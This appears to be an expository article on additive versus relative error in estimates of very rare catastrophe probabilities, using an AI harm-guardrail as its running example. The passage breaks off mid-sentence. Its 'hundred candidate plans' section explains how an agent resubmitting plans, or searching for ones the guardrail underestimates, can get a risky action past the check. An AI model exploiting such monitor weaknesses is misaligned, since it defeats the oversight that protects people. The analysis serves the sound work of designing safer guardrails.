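# Relative and additive error in estimates of very small catastrophe probabilities

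## What are additive and relative error, and why do they part for tiny probabilities?

Additive and relative error are two ways to compare a probability estimate with a reference probability. Additive error is the difference between the two numbers. Relative error is their ratio, the factor by which the estimate is too high or too low. For events of moderate probability, such as rain tomorrow or a candidate's victory, the choice seldom matters, because an estimate that is close by one measure is close by the other. For very rare events, however, an estimate can be within a tenth of a percentage point of the reference and still be wrong by a factor of ten thousand.

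If p is the reference probability and q is the estimate, the additive error is |q − p|. The ratio q/p measures the relative error, which some authors call multiplicative error. The ratio is 1 when the estimate is exact, 2 when the estimate is double the reference and 0.1 when it is a tenth of the reference. Relative error can also be expressed as a percentage of p, but this works badly for underestimates. An estimate of one tenth of p is 90 percent off and an estimate of one ten-thousandth of p is 99.99 percent off, even though their ratios, 0.1 and 0.0001, differ by a factor of a thousand.

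### A guardrail with a one-in-a-million threshold

Suppose an AI system may act only through a guardrail, a component that estimates the probability that a proposed action leads to a specified catastrophe. The guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is at or above a threshold t, which the designers set at one in a million (10⁻⁶).

For one action, the reference probability of catastrophe is one in a thousand (10⁻³), but the guardrail's estimate is one in ten million (10⁻⁷). The additive error is 0.001 − 0.0000001 = 0.0009999, or about 0.001. The estimate is too low by a factor of 10,000. Because it falls below the threshold, the action goes ahead at a thousand times the risk the designers meant to allow.

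Another action has a reference probability of 0.500 and an estimate of 0.501. The additive error is again about 0.001, though very slightly larger than before. The ratio of estimate to reference is only 1.002, and the error doesn't affect the decision because the guardrail blocks the action at either figure. A certificate that every estimate lies within 0.001 of its reference would cover both actions.

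The arithmetic behind this is short. The ratio and the difference are linked by

q/p − 1 = (q − p)/p,

so a fixed additive error turns into a larger and larger relative error as p shrinks. If all that anyone knows is that |q − p| is at most ε, then q/p lies somewhere between 1 − ε/p and 1 + ε/p. Take ε = 0.001. At p = 0.5 the ratio must lie between 0.998 and 1.002. At p = 0.01 the range is 0.9 to 1.1, which is still respectable. At p = 0.001 it runs from 0 to 2, and from there down the bound permits every underestimate, however extreme, including an estimate of exactly zero. Overestimates stay limited, but loosely: at p = 10⁻⁶ the estimate may be up to 1,001 times too high.

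A program that printed 0 for every event rarer than one in a thousand would therefore meet the 0.001 standard on all of them, without indicating which are more likely. Relative accuracy on a rare event, however, guarantees additive accuracy. If q is within a factor of two of p, the additive error is at most p, so for a one-in-a-million event it is at most one in a million. Additive accuracy guarantees relative accuracy only when the permitted error is small compared with p.

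### Odds and log-odds

Much of the literature on prediction uses odds instead of probabilities. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1, and a probability of 0.9 gives odds of 9. When p is small, the denominator is nearly 1, so the odds and the probability are nearly equal. At p = 0.001 the odds are 0.001001, and at p = 10⁻⁶ the two differ by one part in a million.

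An odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another, and for rare events it nearly equals the ratio of the probabilities. Epidemiologists depend on this, since in a case-control study, which starts from people who already have a disease and people who do not, they cannot estimate the risks directly but can estimate the odds ratio. Rosendaal and Reitsma (2006), in *Authors' Reply*, defended the practice against a critic by factoring the expression. For two risks p₁ and p₀,

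odds ratio = (p₁/p₀) ÷ [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)],

and when both risks are low the term in square brackets is close to 1. A worked case in *Key Measures in Epidemiology* has risks of 0.010 and 0.001, which give a probability ratio of 10 and an odds ratio of 10.1. The match tightens as the risks fall. It fails badly for common events: probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 have a ratio of 1.8 and an odds ratio of 9. In the guardrail example, with 10⁻³ against 10⁻⁷, the odds ratio is about 10,010 where the probability ratio is 10,000, and for any practical purpose the two are interchangeable.

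Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so multiplying the odds by a given factor always shifts the log-odds by the same amount. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, one in a thousand has −6.91, one in a million has −13.82 and one in ten million has −16.12. Each tenfold drop in a small probability lowers the log-odds by about 2.30, so an estimate ten times too high is as far from the truth on this scale as one ten times too low.

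The log-odds scale also removes an ambiguity in relative error, which depends on whether one asks about harm or about safety. Suppose the guardrail instead estimates the probability that an action does *not* end in catastrophe. In the running example, the reference is then 0.999 and the estimate 0.9999999, and their ratio of 1.001 looks excellent. The log-odds gap is 9.21 for both questions, with only the sign changed. For a rare harm, relative error always means the ratio of the harm probabilities, not of their complements.

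The table sets several cases side by side.

| Reference p | Estimate q | Additive error | Ratio q/p | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.001 | 1.002 | 0.004 |
| 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.001 | 1.01 | 0.011 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 2 | 0.694 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.001001 | 0.001 | 1,001 | 6.910 |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0009999 | 1/10,000 | 9.211 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0000009 | 1/10 | 2.303 |

The additive error is nearly constant across the first five rows, while the log-odds gap grows more than two-thousandfold. In the last row, the additive error is about a thousand times smaller than in any other row, but the estimate is still wrong by a factor of ten.

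These measures all describe a single estimate, but developers of learned predictors usually score many estimates and report the average loss. Log loss is −ln q when the event happens and −ln(1 − q) when it does not. The Brier score is the squared difference between q and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Both losses are lowest on average when q equals the event's true probability. A predictor's excess loss is its average loss minus the lowest attainable average.

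### What the estimate is an estimate of

The reference probability p for a fair die follows from how the die works. We can't get the probability that a novel action leads to catastrophe this way, because there is no such mechanism and no long record of repetitions, so p needs a separate definition.

One candidate is the Bayesian posterior. It starts from a prior, which assigns each theory of how the world works a weight before any data come in. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability of the observed data under that theory, then scales the results to add up to one. The posterior probability of an event is the average of all the theories' predictions, using these new weights. The sum over every possible theory is far too large to carry out, but developers can instead train a neural network on an objective that reaches its minimum only when the network's answers equal the posterior's,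 and use its quick answers as approximations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system of this kind, called Scientist AI, as an alternative to AI agents. It would explain and predict without pursuing goals. One intended use is as a guardrail that would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action causes harm and block the action if the estimate crossed a threshold. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and the guardrail is to be the system's first use.

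Such a predictor can be wrong in two ways. The network's estimate may differ from the posterior, and the posterior may differ from the world. More computation reduces the first error but not the second, which shrinks with more informative data, a better prior or a wider range of theories. Bengio and colleagues make a corresponding distinction in their 2025 proposal between "computational uncertainty", which further training could remove, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a shortage of data.

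A small invented case produces the numbers of the running example and shows both gaps. Suppose the data leave two theories standing. The benign theory has a posterior weight of 0.999 and gives the action a 10⁻⁷ chance of catastrophe. The alarming theory has a weight of 0.001 and makes catastrophe certain. The posterior probability of catastrophe is

0.999 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.001,

and nearly all of it comes from the alarming theory. A network that never came across that theory in training would answer 10⁻⁷. It would have misplaced only a thousandth of the total weight, and its answer would be too low by a factor of 10,000. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that training can fail like this. They compare the search for good theories to a visually impaired person looking for all the world's mountains with nothing but an altimeter: short of visiting every spot on the map, there is no guarantee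 of having found them all. They suggest feeding in every theory that human scientists have already proposed, which at least rules out overlooking a known one.

The posterior also differs from the action's real chance of catastrophe. One of the two theories is true, so the real chance is either 10⁻⁷ or 1, and the posterior's 10⁻³ matches neither. It is still the right number to act on for someone who has only these data, because if the posterior's weights on the two theories are sound, about one in a thousand situations of this kind ends in catastrophe. The network's mistake is hard to detect afterwards because in the other 999 situations the benign theory is true, the network's estimate of 10⁻⁷ matches the real chance by luck, and nothing happens that would reveal the error.

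Since the average over theories can fall well short of the real risk, some of Bengio's earlier work looks for a cautious upper bound instead. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is correct, but nobody knows which. A vote gives the wrong answer whenever that member is outnumbered, but the most pessimistic member's estimate is always at least the true risk. When the theories are not equally plausible, the method selects the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability. In the two-theory case, the products are about 10⁻⁷ for the benign theory and 10⁻³ for the alarming one, so the method uses the alarming theory's harm probability of 1 and the guardrail refuses.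 Bengio and colleagues prove that this estimate is at least the true harm probability once there are enough data, provided that the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source, and that the prior gives the true theory some weight.

But the proof takes the posterior weights as given. If a network has not found the alarming theory, the cautious method cannot select it and returns 10⁻⁷, as the average did. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* lists as an open problem how to correct conservatively for the dangerous errors of an imperfect learned predictor.

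For a predictor of this type, then, p has to mean the posterior when we ask how well the network has learned, and the real-world probability when we ask how dangerous the action is. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which gives the formal safety argument for Scientist AI, uses the posterior as its standard. It defines a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount. For rare harms, this limits the ratio by which the answer can raise the probability of harm. The paper's assumption about the predictor's accuracy, however, concerns the additive gap between the estimate and the posterior.

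## Why does a one-in-a-million threshold demand relative accuracy?

A refusal threshold expresses how bad a catastrophe would be compared with what the action could achieve. Suppose that acting brings a benefit B, that refusing brings nothing, and that a catastrophe costs L, in the same units as B. An action with probability p of catastrophe has an expected cost of pL, so the guardrail should refuse when pL exceeds B. That happens when p exceeds

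t = B/L.

Designers who choose a threshold of one in a million are in effect judging the catastrophe to be a million times as bad as the benefit is good.

Recent AI laws suggest a figure for L. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to mitigate risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. If L is $1 billion, the formula gives a threshold of one in a million for an action worth $1,000 and one in ten billion for an action worth ten cents.

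### What a wrong decision costs

When the guardrail releases an action that it should have refused, the net loss is pL − B. Since L = B/t, this equals

B(p/t − 1).

The loss, as a multiple of the benefit, therefore depends on the ratio of the risk to the threshold. In the running example, with p = 10⁻³ and t = 10⁻⁶, the loss is 999 times the benefit.

A false refusal loses B − pL, or B(1 − p/t), which is never more than the benefit of the refused action. A false release can lose up to L − B, which is 999,999 times that benefit at this threshold. But false refusals can be far more numerous, and by the designers' own valuation, a million needless refusals of harmless actions lose as much as one catastrophe. A guardrail that estimated every probability as 0.001 would block every harmless action, even though its estimates for those actions would all be within 0.001 of the truth.

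A guarantee of relative accuracy limits both losses. If every estimate is within a factor k of its reference, the guardrail releases only actions with p below kt, so the loss from a false release is less than k − 1 times the action's benefit. That limit equals the benefit for a factor of two and nine times the benefit for a factor of ten. If every estimate is instead guaranteed only to be within ε of its reference, the guardrail can release actions with p up to t + ε, and the loss can reach ε/t times the benefit. With a one-in-a-million threshold and ε = 0.001, that is 1,000 times the benefit.

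A safety margin can make up for a poor estimator if its estimates are guaranteed to be within a factor of three of the true risk. If the guardrail refuses whenever its estimate reaches t/3, it blocks every action whose risk is above the threshold t, but it also needlessly refuses some actions with risks between t/9 and t. With an additive guarantee of 0.001, the cutoff would have to be t − 0.001, which is below zero, so the guardrail would refuse everything.

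### The case for additive error

There is a good argument that additive error is the right measure. Expected loss is linear in p, so raising the chance of catastrophe from 0.500 to 0.501 adds 0.001L, and so does raising it from zero to 0.001. Someone who cares about expected loss has no reason to mind the second change more because it is proportionally larger. The loss L is also finite, so an estimator with an additive error of at most ε misstates the expected loss by at most εL. If L is set to 1, a certified error of 0.001 misstates the expected loss by at most 0.001.

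All of this is correct, but that last figure is measured in whole catastrophes. On the same scale B is 0.000001, so the loss from the error can be a thousand times the action's benefit. If the harm were only twice as large as the benefit, the threshold would be 0.5 and the loss from the same error would be at most 0.002 times the benefit. We have to multiply an additive error by the stakes to know how much it matters.

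The multiplication also shows how small the additive error has to be. If every estimate is within δt of its reference, wrongly taking or rejecting an action loses at most δB. To keep that loss below a tenth of the benefit at a threshold of one in a million, the error must stay below 10⁻⁷, which is a relative error of about 10 percent for an action whose risk is close to the threshold. A low average loss over many queries isn't enough, because the guarantee has to hold for the particular action being considered.

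Large relative errors can be harmless away from the threshold. Mistaking a risk of 10⁻¹² for one of 10⁻⁹ is a thousandfold error, but the guardrail correctly releases the action in both cases. The table shows this and other examples for t = 10⁻⁶.

| Reference p | Estimate q | Ratio q/p | Additive error divided by t | Decision | Loss in benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 1,000 | 0.001 | Rightly acts | 0 |
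| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 | 1.5 | Wrongly refuses | 0.5 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1/4 | 1.5 | Wrongly acts | 1 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 1/100 | 9.9 | Wrongly acts | 9 |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ | 1/10,000 | 999.9 | Wrongly acts | 999 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1/50 | 490,000 | Rightly refuses | 0 |

The last row shows that even an error that is enormous relative to the threshold can be harmless, because a guardrail doesn't need a precise estimate for an action that is plainly too dangerous. The estimate only has to fall on the right side of t, except when p is so close to t that either decision would do little harm.

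Relative accuracy is useful only up to a point, because the threshold depends on L, the cost of a catastrophe, which nobody knows to within 10 percent. If L is ten times larger than the designers assumed, the threshold should be ten times lower, and the guardrail makes the same errors as if it had underestimated every probability tenfold. Reducing the error in p from a factor of two to a few percent would gain little while L remains uncertain by a factor of ten.

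### A billion actions a day

The threshold applies to one action at a time. If a system takes a billion actions a day, each with a risk just under one in a million, the expected number of catastrophes is close to 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 1,000 a day, even if every estimate is exact.

By the cost derivation, this is an acceptable trade. A billion actions bring benefits of 10⁹B, which equals 1,000L when t is one in a million, so expected harm and benefit balance in total just as they do for each action. But the derivation relies on a weak assumption, that the harms of separate catastrophes add up. A society that could recover from one catastrophe might not recover from ten in a week, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would also end all later benefits. To cap the expected total, designers would have to divide the cap by the number of actions. Allowing one expected catastrophe per century at a billion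 actions a day gives a threshold of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

British aviation regulators made a division like this in the 1960s, when they certified Concorde. According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on certifying aircraft systems, the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly 10 percent of them to the aircraft's systems. This gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system failures together. Adding up every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA still uses that figure.

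Dividing a budget doesn't change the relative accuracy an estimator needs, but it reduces the additive error designers can allow. In the once-a-century case, the additive error must be below 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ to stay within a tenth of the threshold.

Confusing 10⁻¹² with 10⁻⁹ does no harm when the guardrail compares each action with a fixed threshold of one in a million, but scale also matters here. Over a billion actions a day, a risk of 10⁻⁹ per action means one expected catastrophe a day, while 10⁻¹² means one in about three years. Anyone who adds up the estimates to track a total risk budget therefore needs them to be accurate far below the per-action threshold. Anterola and colleagues include volume in their method for AI misuse. They calculate expected annual harm by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm per success, so the total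 can grow even if the risk per attempt stays the same.

### A hundred candidate plans

If the guardrail rejects an agent's plan, the agent can submit another. Suppose it submits 100 plans, each with a true risk of 10⁻⁵, which is ten times the threshold. Suppose also that the guardrail's errors are independent and normally distributed on the log₁₀ scale, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. This is a fairly good estimator, since about two-thirds of its estimates are within a factor of 3.2 of the true risk.

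A plan passes only if its estimate is too low by a factor of ten, which is one unit of log₁₀ or two standard deviations. The chance of that is 2.3 percent for any one plan. The chance that at least one of the 100 passes is

1 − (1 − 0.023)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

Choosing the plan with the lowest estimate widens the gap between estimate and truth further. The lowest of 100 such estimates is typically about 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is below the one-in-a-million threshold, but the plan's true risk is about 18 times the estimate.

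Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who picks the option with the best estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased, because the selection favours overestimated options. In their simplest example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options all have a true value of zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The best-looking option then has an average estimate of 0.85. The effect shrinks as the true values move further apart, but more slowly than the 2006 article reported. Their 2007 correction gives an expected disappointment of 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22, when the true values are one standard deviation apart.

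An audit of additive error would almost certainly miss the problem with the 100 plans, because the chance that any of the estimates is more than 0.001 from the truth is only about 0.3 percent. Improving relative accuracy so that the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and a typical error is a factor of 1.8, puts the threshold four standard deviations away. The chance that any plan passes then drops from 90 percent to about 0.3 percent.

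The 90 percent figure depends on the guardrail's errors being independent. If the plans are variants of one idea, the errors will probably be similar, and the chance that at least one plan passes falls towards 2.3 percent. An agent that searched for plans whose risk the guardrail underestimates would raise that chance.

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. Suppose the designers know that plans of this type have risks centred on 10⁻⁵, with a spread of 0.5 on the log₁₀ scale, equal to the spread of the guardrail's errors. The adjustment then moves each estimate halfway to 10⁻⁵ on that scale, so a raw estimate of 6 × 10⁻⁷ becomes about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. The expected risk is higher, about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, because underestimating by a given factor adds more to it than overestimating by the same factor subtracts. The guardrail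 refuses the plan at either figure. An exact Bayesian posterior with a sound prior already includes this adjustment, but a neural network that approximates the posterior needs a correction for any errors the approximation adds.

### Where official thresholds come from

One in a million is a familiar figure in safety regulation, though it usually limits something other than a single action. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), generally considers a person's risk of death insignificant and adequately controlled if it is below one in a million a year. The background risk of death, averaged over a lifetime, is about one in a hundred a year. The document grew out of earlier guidance on nuclear power, which HSE traces to a recommendation in the 1986 report of the Sizewell B power station inquiry that the regulator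 publish tolerable levels of risk.

In the same document, HSE regards a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, or 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public, as unacceptable whatever the benefits. For an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 people or more, the limit is 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE calls all these figures guidelines, not rigid benchmarks.

A yearly limit on the risk to each person can't be used as the limit for each action. If one action a day exposes the same person to a risk of just under one in a million, that person's risk over a year is about 1 in 2,700, well over the limit for the public. HSE also warns that a low average risk to each individual can still add up to a total that society won't accept.

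HSE bases its upper limits on the idea that everyone has a right to some level of protection, not on a ratio of benefit to cost. It objects that pure cost-benefit reasoning places no ceiling on risk. But it also thinks fixed limits often force regulators to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases, and so to require safety measures at disproportionate cost. HSE therefore applies fixed limits to the highest risks and mainly weighs costs against benefits below them.

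The weighing of benefit against risk is deliberately tilted towards safety. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for inspectors of major chemical sites, valued the avoidance of one statistical death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It also mentioned a suggestion that operators should spend up to ten times the value of the safety benefit on reducing the gravest tolerable risks. At that valuation, an action that exposes one person to a one-in-a-million risk of death has to be worth £1.65, or £16.50 with the full factor of ten. That factor lowers the threshold from B/L to B/(10L), but an estimator needs the same relative accuracy near the new threshold as it did near the old one, and also near a threshold based on rights.

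Rocket launches match the guardrail more closely, because the limit applies to each launch and a launch that exceeds it may not go ahead. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria* limits the probability of a casualty to 10⁻⁶ for any individual member of the public, excluding personnel at neighbouring launch operations. It also limits the expected number of casualties among the public to 10⁻⁴ per launch. This second limit accounts for how many people are exposed. If 1,000 people each faced the maximum individual risk, the expected number would be 10⁻³, ten times too high. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) applied the individual limit to each hazard separately. The current rule applies it to debris, toxic release and blast together, which is stricter for a rocket that poses all three.

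Aviation regulators also specify how far a calculated probability may exceed the target. For a catastrophic failure, the FAA asks for an average probability "on the order of" 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, and a calculated value up to three times that can qualify. The tolerance has to be a ratio at this level, because an additive tolerance of 0.001 would permit a failure that destroyed an aircraft every thousand flight hours. The FAA allows larger factors case by case. It generally doesn't accept a calculation alone, because the analysis is too uncertain. It separately requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

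### What AI developers put numbers on

Frontier AI developers mostly don't set limits of this kind. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, distinguishes risk thresholds, which quantify the likelihood or severity of an outcome, from capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. Capability thresholds are the most common type for biosafety. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they are also the most common type for frontier AI generally, and contrasts this with aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

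The thresholds for cyberattacks are typical. Anterola and colleagues set out the wording of three leading developers' policies, and none of it includes a probability. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" without defining "severe". OpenAI's thresholds describe abilities, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no cyber threshold. The definition of a catastrophe in SB 53 and the RAISE Act sets a minimum size but no acceptable probability.

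In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it will tolerate. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that developers define this in the style of those older industries, as a probability of a specified amount of harm per year.

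Those numbers are hard to estimate. When Anterola and colleagues tried to express cyber thresholds as expected annual harm, they had to use their own illustrative guesses for the number of attacks and the chance of success. They judged the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support any figure.

xAI is a partial exception. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) promises quantitative thresholds, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists the two that the company had in place that November. Its models were to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Both are rates of behaviour on a test and not probabilities of catastrophe. They are also common enough for additive accuracy to suffice, since an error of 0.001 on a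 limit of 1 in 20 is a relative error of only 2 percent.

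## What do divergence and total-variation bounds say about a rare event?

Most accuracy theorems for learned predictors bound a distance between the reference distribution P, which gives every event its reference probability, and the model's distribution Q. They seldom bound the error in a single estimate, so anyone who cares about one particular catastrophe has to work out what the distance implies for it. Suppose the model gives catastrophe A a probability of Q(A) = q = 10⁻⁶, and a theorem guarantees that the distance between P and Q is at most 0.01. Depending on which distance the theorem uses, the upper limit on the reference probability P(A) = p could be about 0.01 or about 1.01 × 10⁻⁶.

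### From a distance to a bound on one event

The same argument gives the bound for every distance considered here. We can merge all the outcomes in which the catastrophe happens into one outcome, and all the others into a second. Each distribution then has only two outcomes, and the probability of catastrophe is p in one and q in the other. Merging discards information, so it can't increase the distance between the two distributions (the data-processing inequality). That distance is therefore still at most 0.01, and the bound is the largest p that satisfies this.

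No argument can give a better bound from the distance alone. Multiplying Q by p/q on every outcome in A and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) on every other outcome gives a probability distribution that assigns A probability p. Its distance from Q is exactly the distance between a coin that lands heads with probability p and one that lands heads with probability q.

Total variation distance is the largest additive difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. If that distance is at most 0.01, then p ≤ q + 0.01. When the model's estimate q is 0.000001, p can be as high as 0.010001, about 10,000 times the estimate.

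KL divergence averages the log ratio of the two distributions over all outcomes x, weighting each outcome by its probability under P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)].

With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Developers meet this quantity often, because a predictor's excess log loss equals its KL divergence from the reference, averaged over queries. The usual route from KL to a single event is Pinsker's inequality,

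|p − q| ≤ √(KL/2).

For two coins with heads probabilities p and q, Pinsker's inequality is that the KL divergence is at least 2(p − q)². We can prove this by subtracting 2(p − q)² from the divergence and treating the result as a function of p. The function and its slope are both zero at p = q. Its second derivative is 1/[p(1 − p)] − 4, which is never negative because p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, so the function never falls below zero. For a divergence of 0.01, Pinsker's inequality allows p to reach 0.0707, which is a looser limit than the total variation bound gives.

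The proof also shows where the inequality loses so much. It replaces 1/[p(1 − p)] with 4, which is exact at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.001 the true figure is about 1,000. We can skip Pinsker and solve the two-coin equation

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] = 0.01

numerically. The answer is p = 0.00157, which is 45 times tighter but still about 1,570 times the model's estimate. The log ratio on A counts only in proportion to P(A), so a badly misjudged event adds little to the average as long as it stays fairly rare. Lowering the model's estimate barely helps. If q were 10⁻¹², a million times smaller, p could still be 0.00052.

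Swapping the two distributions gives KL(Q‖P), which variational inference, a family of methods for approximating a Bayesian posterior, usually minimises. The average is now weighted by Q, so the log ratio on A gets a weight of one in a million. Nearly all the divergence comes from outcomes outside A, to which Q assigns slightly more total probability than P does. Their contribution is about −ln(1 − p), so a divergence of 0.01 corresponds to p of about 0.00996.

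The chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive to underestimates, because it divides by the model's probability:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ [P(x) − Q(x)]²/Q(x).

For two coins the sum simplifies to (p − q)²/[q(1 − q)], so

p ≤ q + √[χ² q(1 − q)].

At a divergence of 0.01, the limit is 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, about a hundred times the estimate. Max-divergence, the largest value of ln[P(A)/Q(A)] over all events A, gives a stricter limit. If the max-divergence is D, then p ≤ e^D q by definition, so the limit at D = 0.01 is 1.01 × 10⁻⁶.

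Rényi divergences fill the range between KL and max-divergence. For an order α greater than 1,

D_α(P‖Q) = [1/(α − 1)] ln Σ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α).

As α falls towards 1 this becomes KL(P‖Q), at α = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), and as α grows without limit it becomes max-divergence. The general bound on an event is

p ≤ (e^(D_α) q)^((α−1)/α).

To prove the bound, we write out the two-coin sum, drop the "no catastrophe" term, which can't be negative, and solve the remaining inequality for p. At a divergence of 0.01, the bound is 0.001 for order 2, 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ for order 10 and 1.16 × 10⁻⁶ for order 100. Keeping the "no catastrophe" term tightens the bounds for orders 2 and 10 to 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.1 × 10⁻⁶.

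The table lists the results for q = 10⁻⁶. Every row except Pinsker's gives the exact two-coin limit. The last column gives the distance a theorem would have to guarantee to show that the risk is at most double the estimate.

| Distance | Largest P(A) at 0.01 | Multiple of the estimate | Distance needed for P(A) ≤ 2q |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖Q), by Pinsker | 0.0707 | 70,700 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| Total variation | 0.0100 | 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
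| KL(Q‖P) | 0.00996 | 9,960 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.00157 | 1,570 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Chi-squared | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ | 101 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Rényi, order 10 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Max-divergence | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.01 | 0.69 |

A developer with a KL guarantee of 0.01 nats would have to make it about 26,000 times smaller to get within a factor of two at this threshold. A max-divergence guarantee of 0.69 nats is enough for any event, however rare.

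### Conditioning on something rare

These bounds concern the unconditional probability of A. A harm query is about the conditional probability of harm given a particular action in a particular situation, and any fully described situation is rare.

Suppose a situation E has probability 1 in 10,000 under both P and Q. Given E, the probability of harm is one half under P but one in a million under Q. The two distributions are otherwise identical. The total variation distance between them is 0.00005 and KL(P‖Q) is 0.0006 nats, yet Q underestimates the probability of harm given E by a factor of 500,000. If E were a hundred times rarer, both measures would be a hundred times smaller, but the error in that conditional probability would be the same. So no positive bound on either measure can rule out an error this large on every conditional query.

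Conditioning on an event can magnify the distance between two distributions in inverse proportion to the event's probability. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proves that if two people start from different priors and see the same evidence, the total variation distance between their posteriors is at most 2/Z times the distance between their priors, where Z is the probability of the evidence. For evidence as rare as E, the multiplier is 20,000. Similarly, the KL divergence after conditioning on E can be as large as the original divergence divided by P(E). Sprungk concludes that Bayesian inference becomes more sensitive to errors in the prior as the data become more informative.

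Researchers who simplify Bayesian networks ran into this problem early. A Bayesian network represents a joint distribution as a graph of variables, each with a table of its probabilities given its parents. Deleting links makes calculation faster, and older methods deleted the links whose removal changed the joint distribution least in KL terms. In *On Bayesian Network Approximation by Edge Deletion*, Choi, Chan and Darwiche (2012) object that a small divergence can "blow up" given particular evidence, an observation they credit to Koller in 1996. They instead build the approximation after the evidence is known, to suit that evidence. On six test networks, their method reached average conditional divergences between 0.002 and 0.12 at settings where it beat a standard approximate algorithm. This is a sensible fix for everyday queries, but for rare events even a divergence of 0.002, read in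 nats and applied to a single variable, would allow an event estimated at 10⁻⁶ to have a probability of 0.0004.

A max-divergence bound can also fail to control conditional probabilities if it limits only how far P exceeds Q. Suppose Q gives E a probability of 0.005 and puts the chance of harm within E at one in a million. Suppose P agrees with Q about the joint event "E and harm", gives "E without harm" no probability, and spreads the freed 0.005 proportionally over everything outside E. No event is then more than about 0.5 percent likelier under P than under Q, which is well within a max-divergence of 0.01. But under P, harm is certain given E. The one-sided bound doesn't stop P from falling far below Q, as it does here for the probability of E, the denominator of the conditional probability.

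### A distance that survives conditioning

Experts who build a Bayesian network by hand need to know which of its numbers they have to get right. In *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (2011), the computer scientists Hei Chan and Adnan Darwiche describe a network for a building with a fire alarm. When people are reported to be leaving and nobody has seen smoke, the network gives a 0.50 probability that someone tampered with the alarm. Raising the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 raises that answer to 0.65, an additive change about nine times as large as the change in the prior. Elsewhere, Chan and Darwiche describe an infinitesimal change in an input that moves an answer by 0.5.

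In the alarm example, the prior odds of tampering rise by a factor of about 1.8, and the odds in the answer rise by the same factor, allowing for rounding. Chan and Darwiche prove that, in general, the relative change in the odds of an input limits the relative change in the odds of any answer, whereas neither additive changes nor ratios of probabilities give such a limit.

For whole distributions, Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, use the distance

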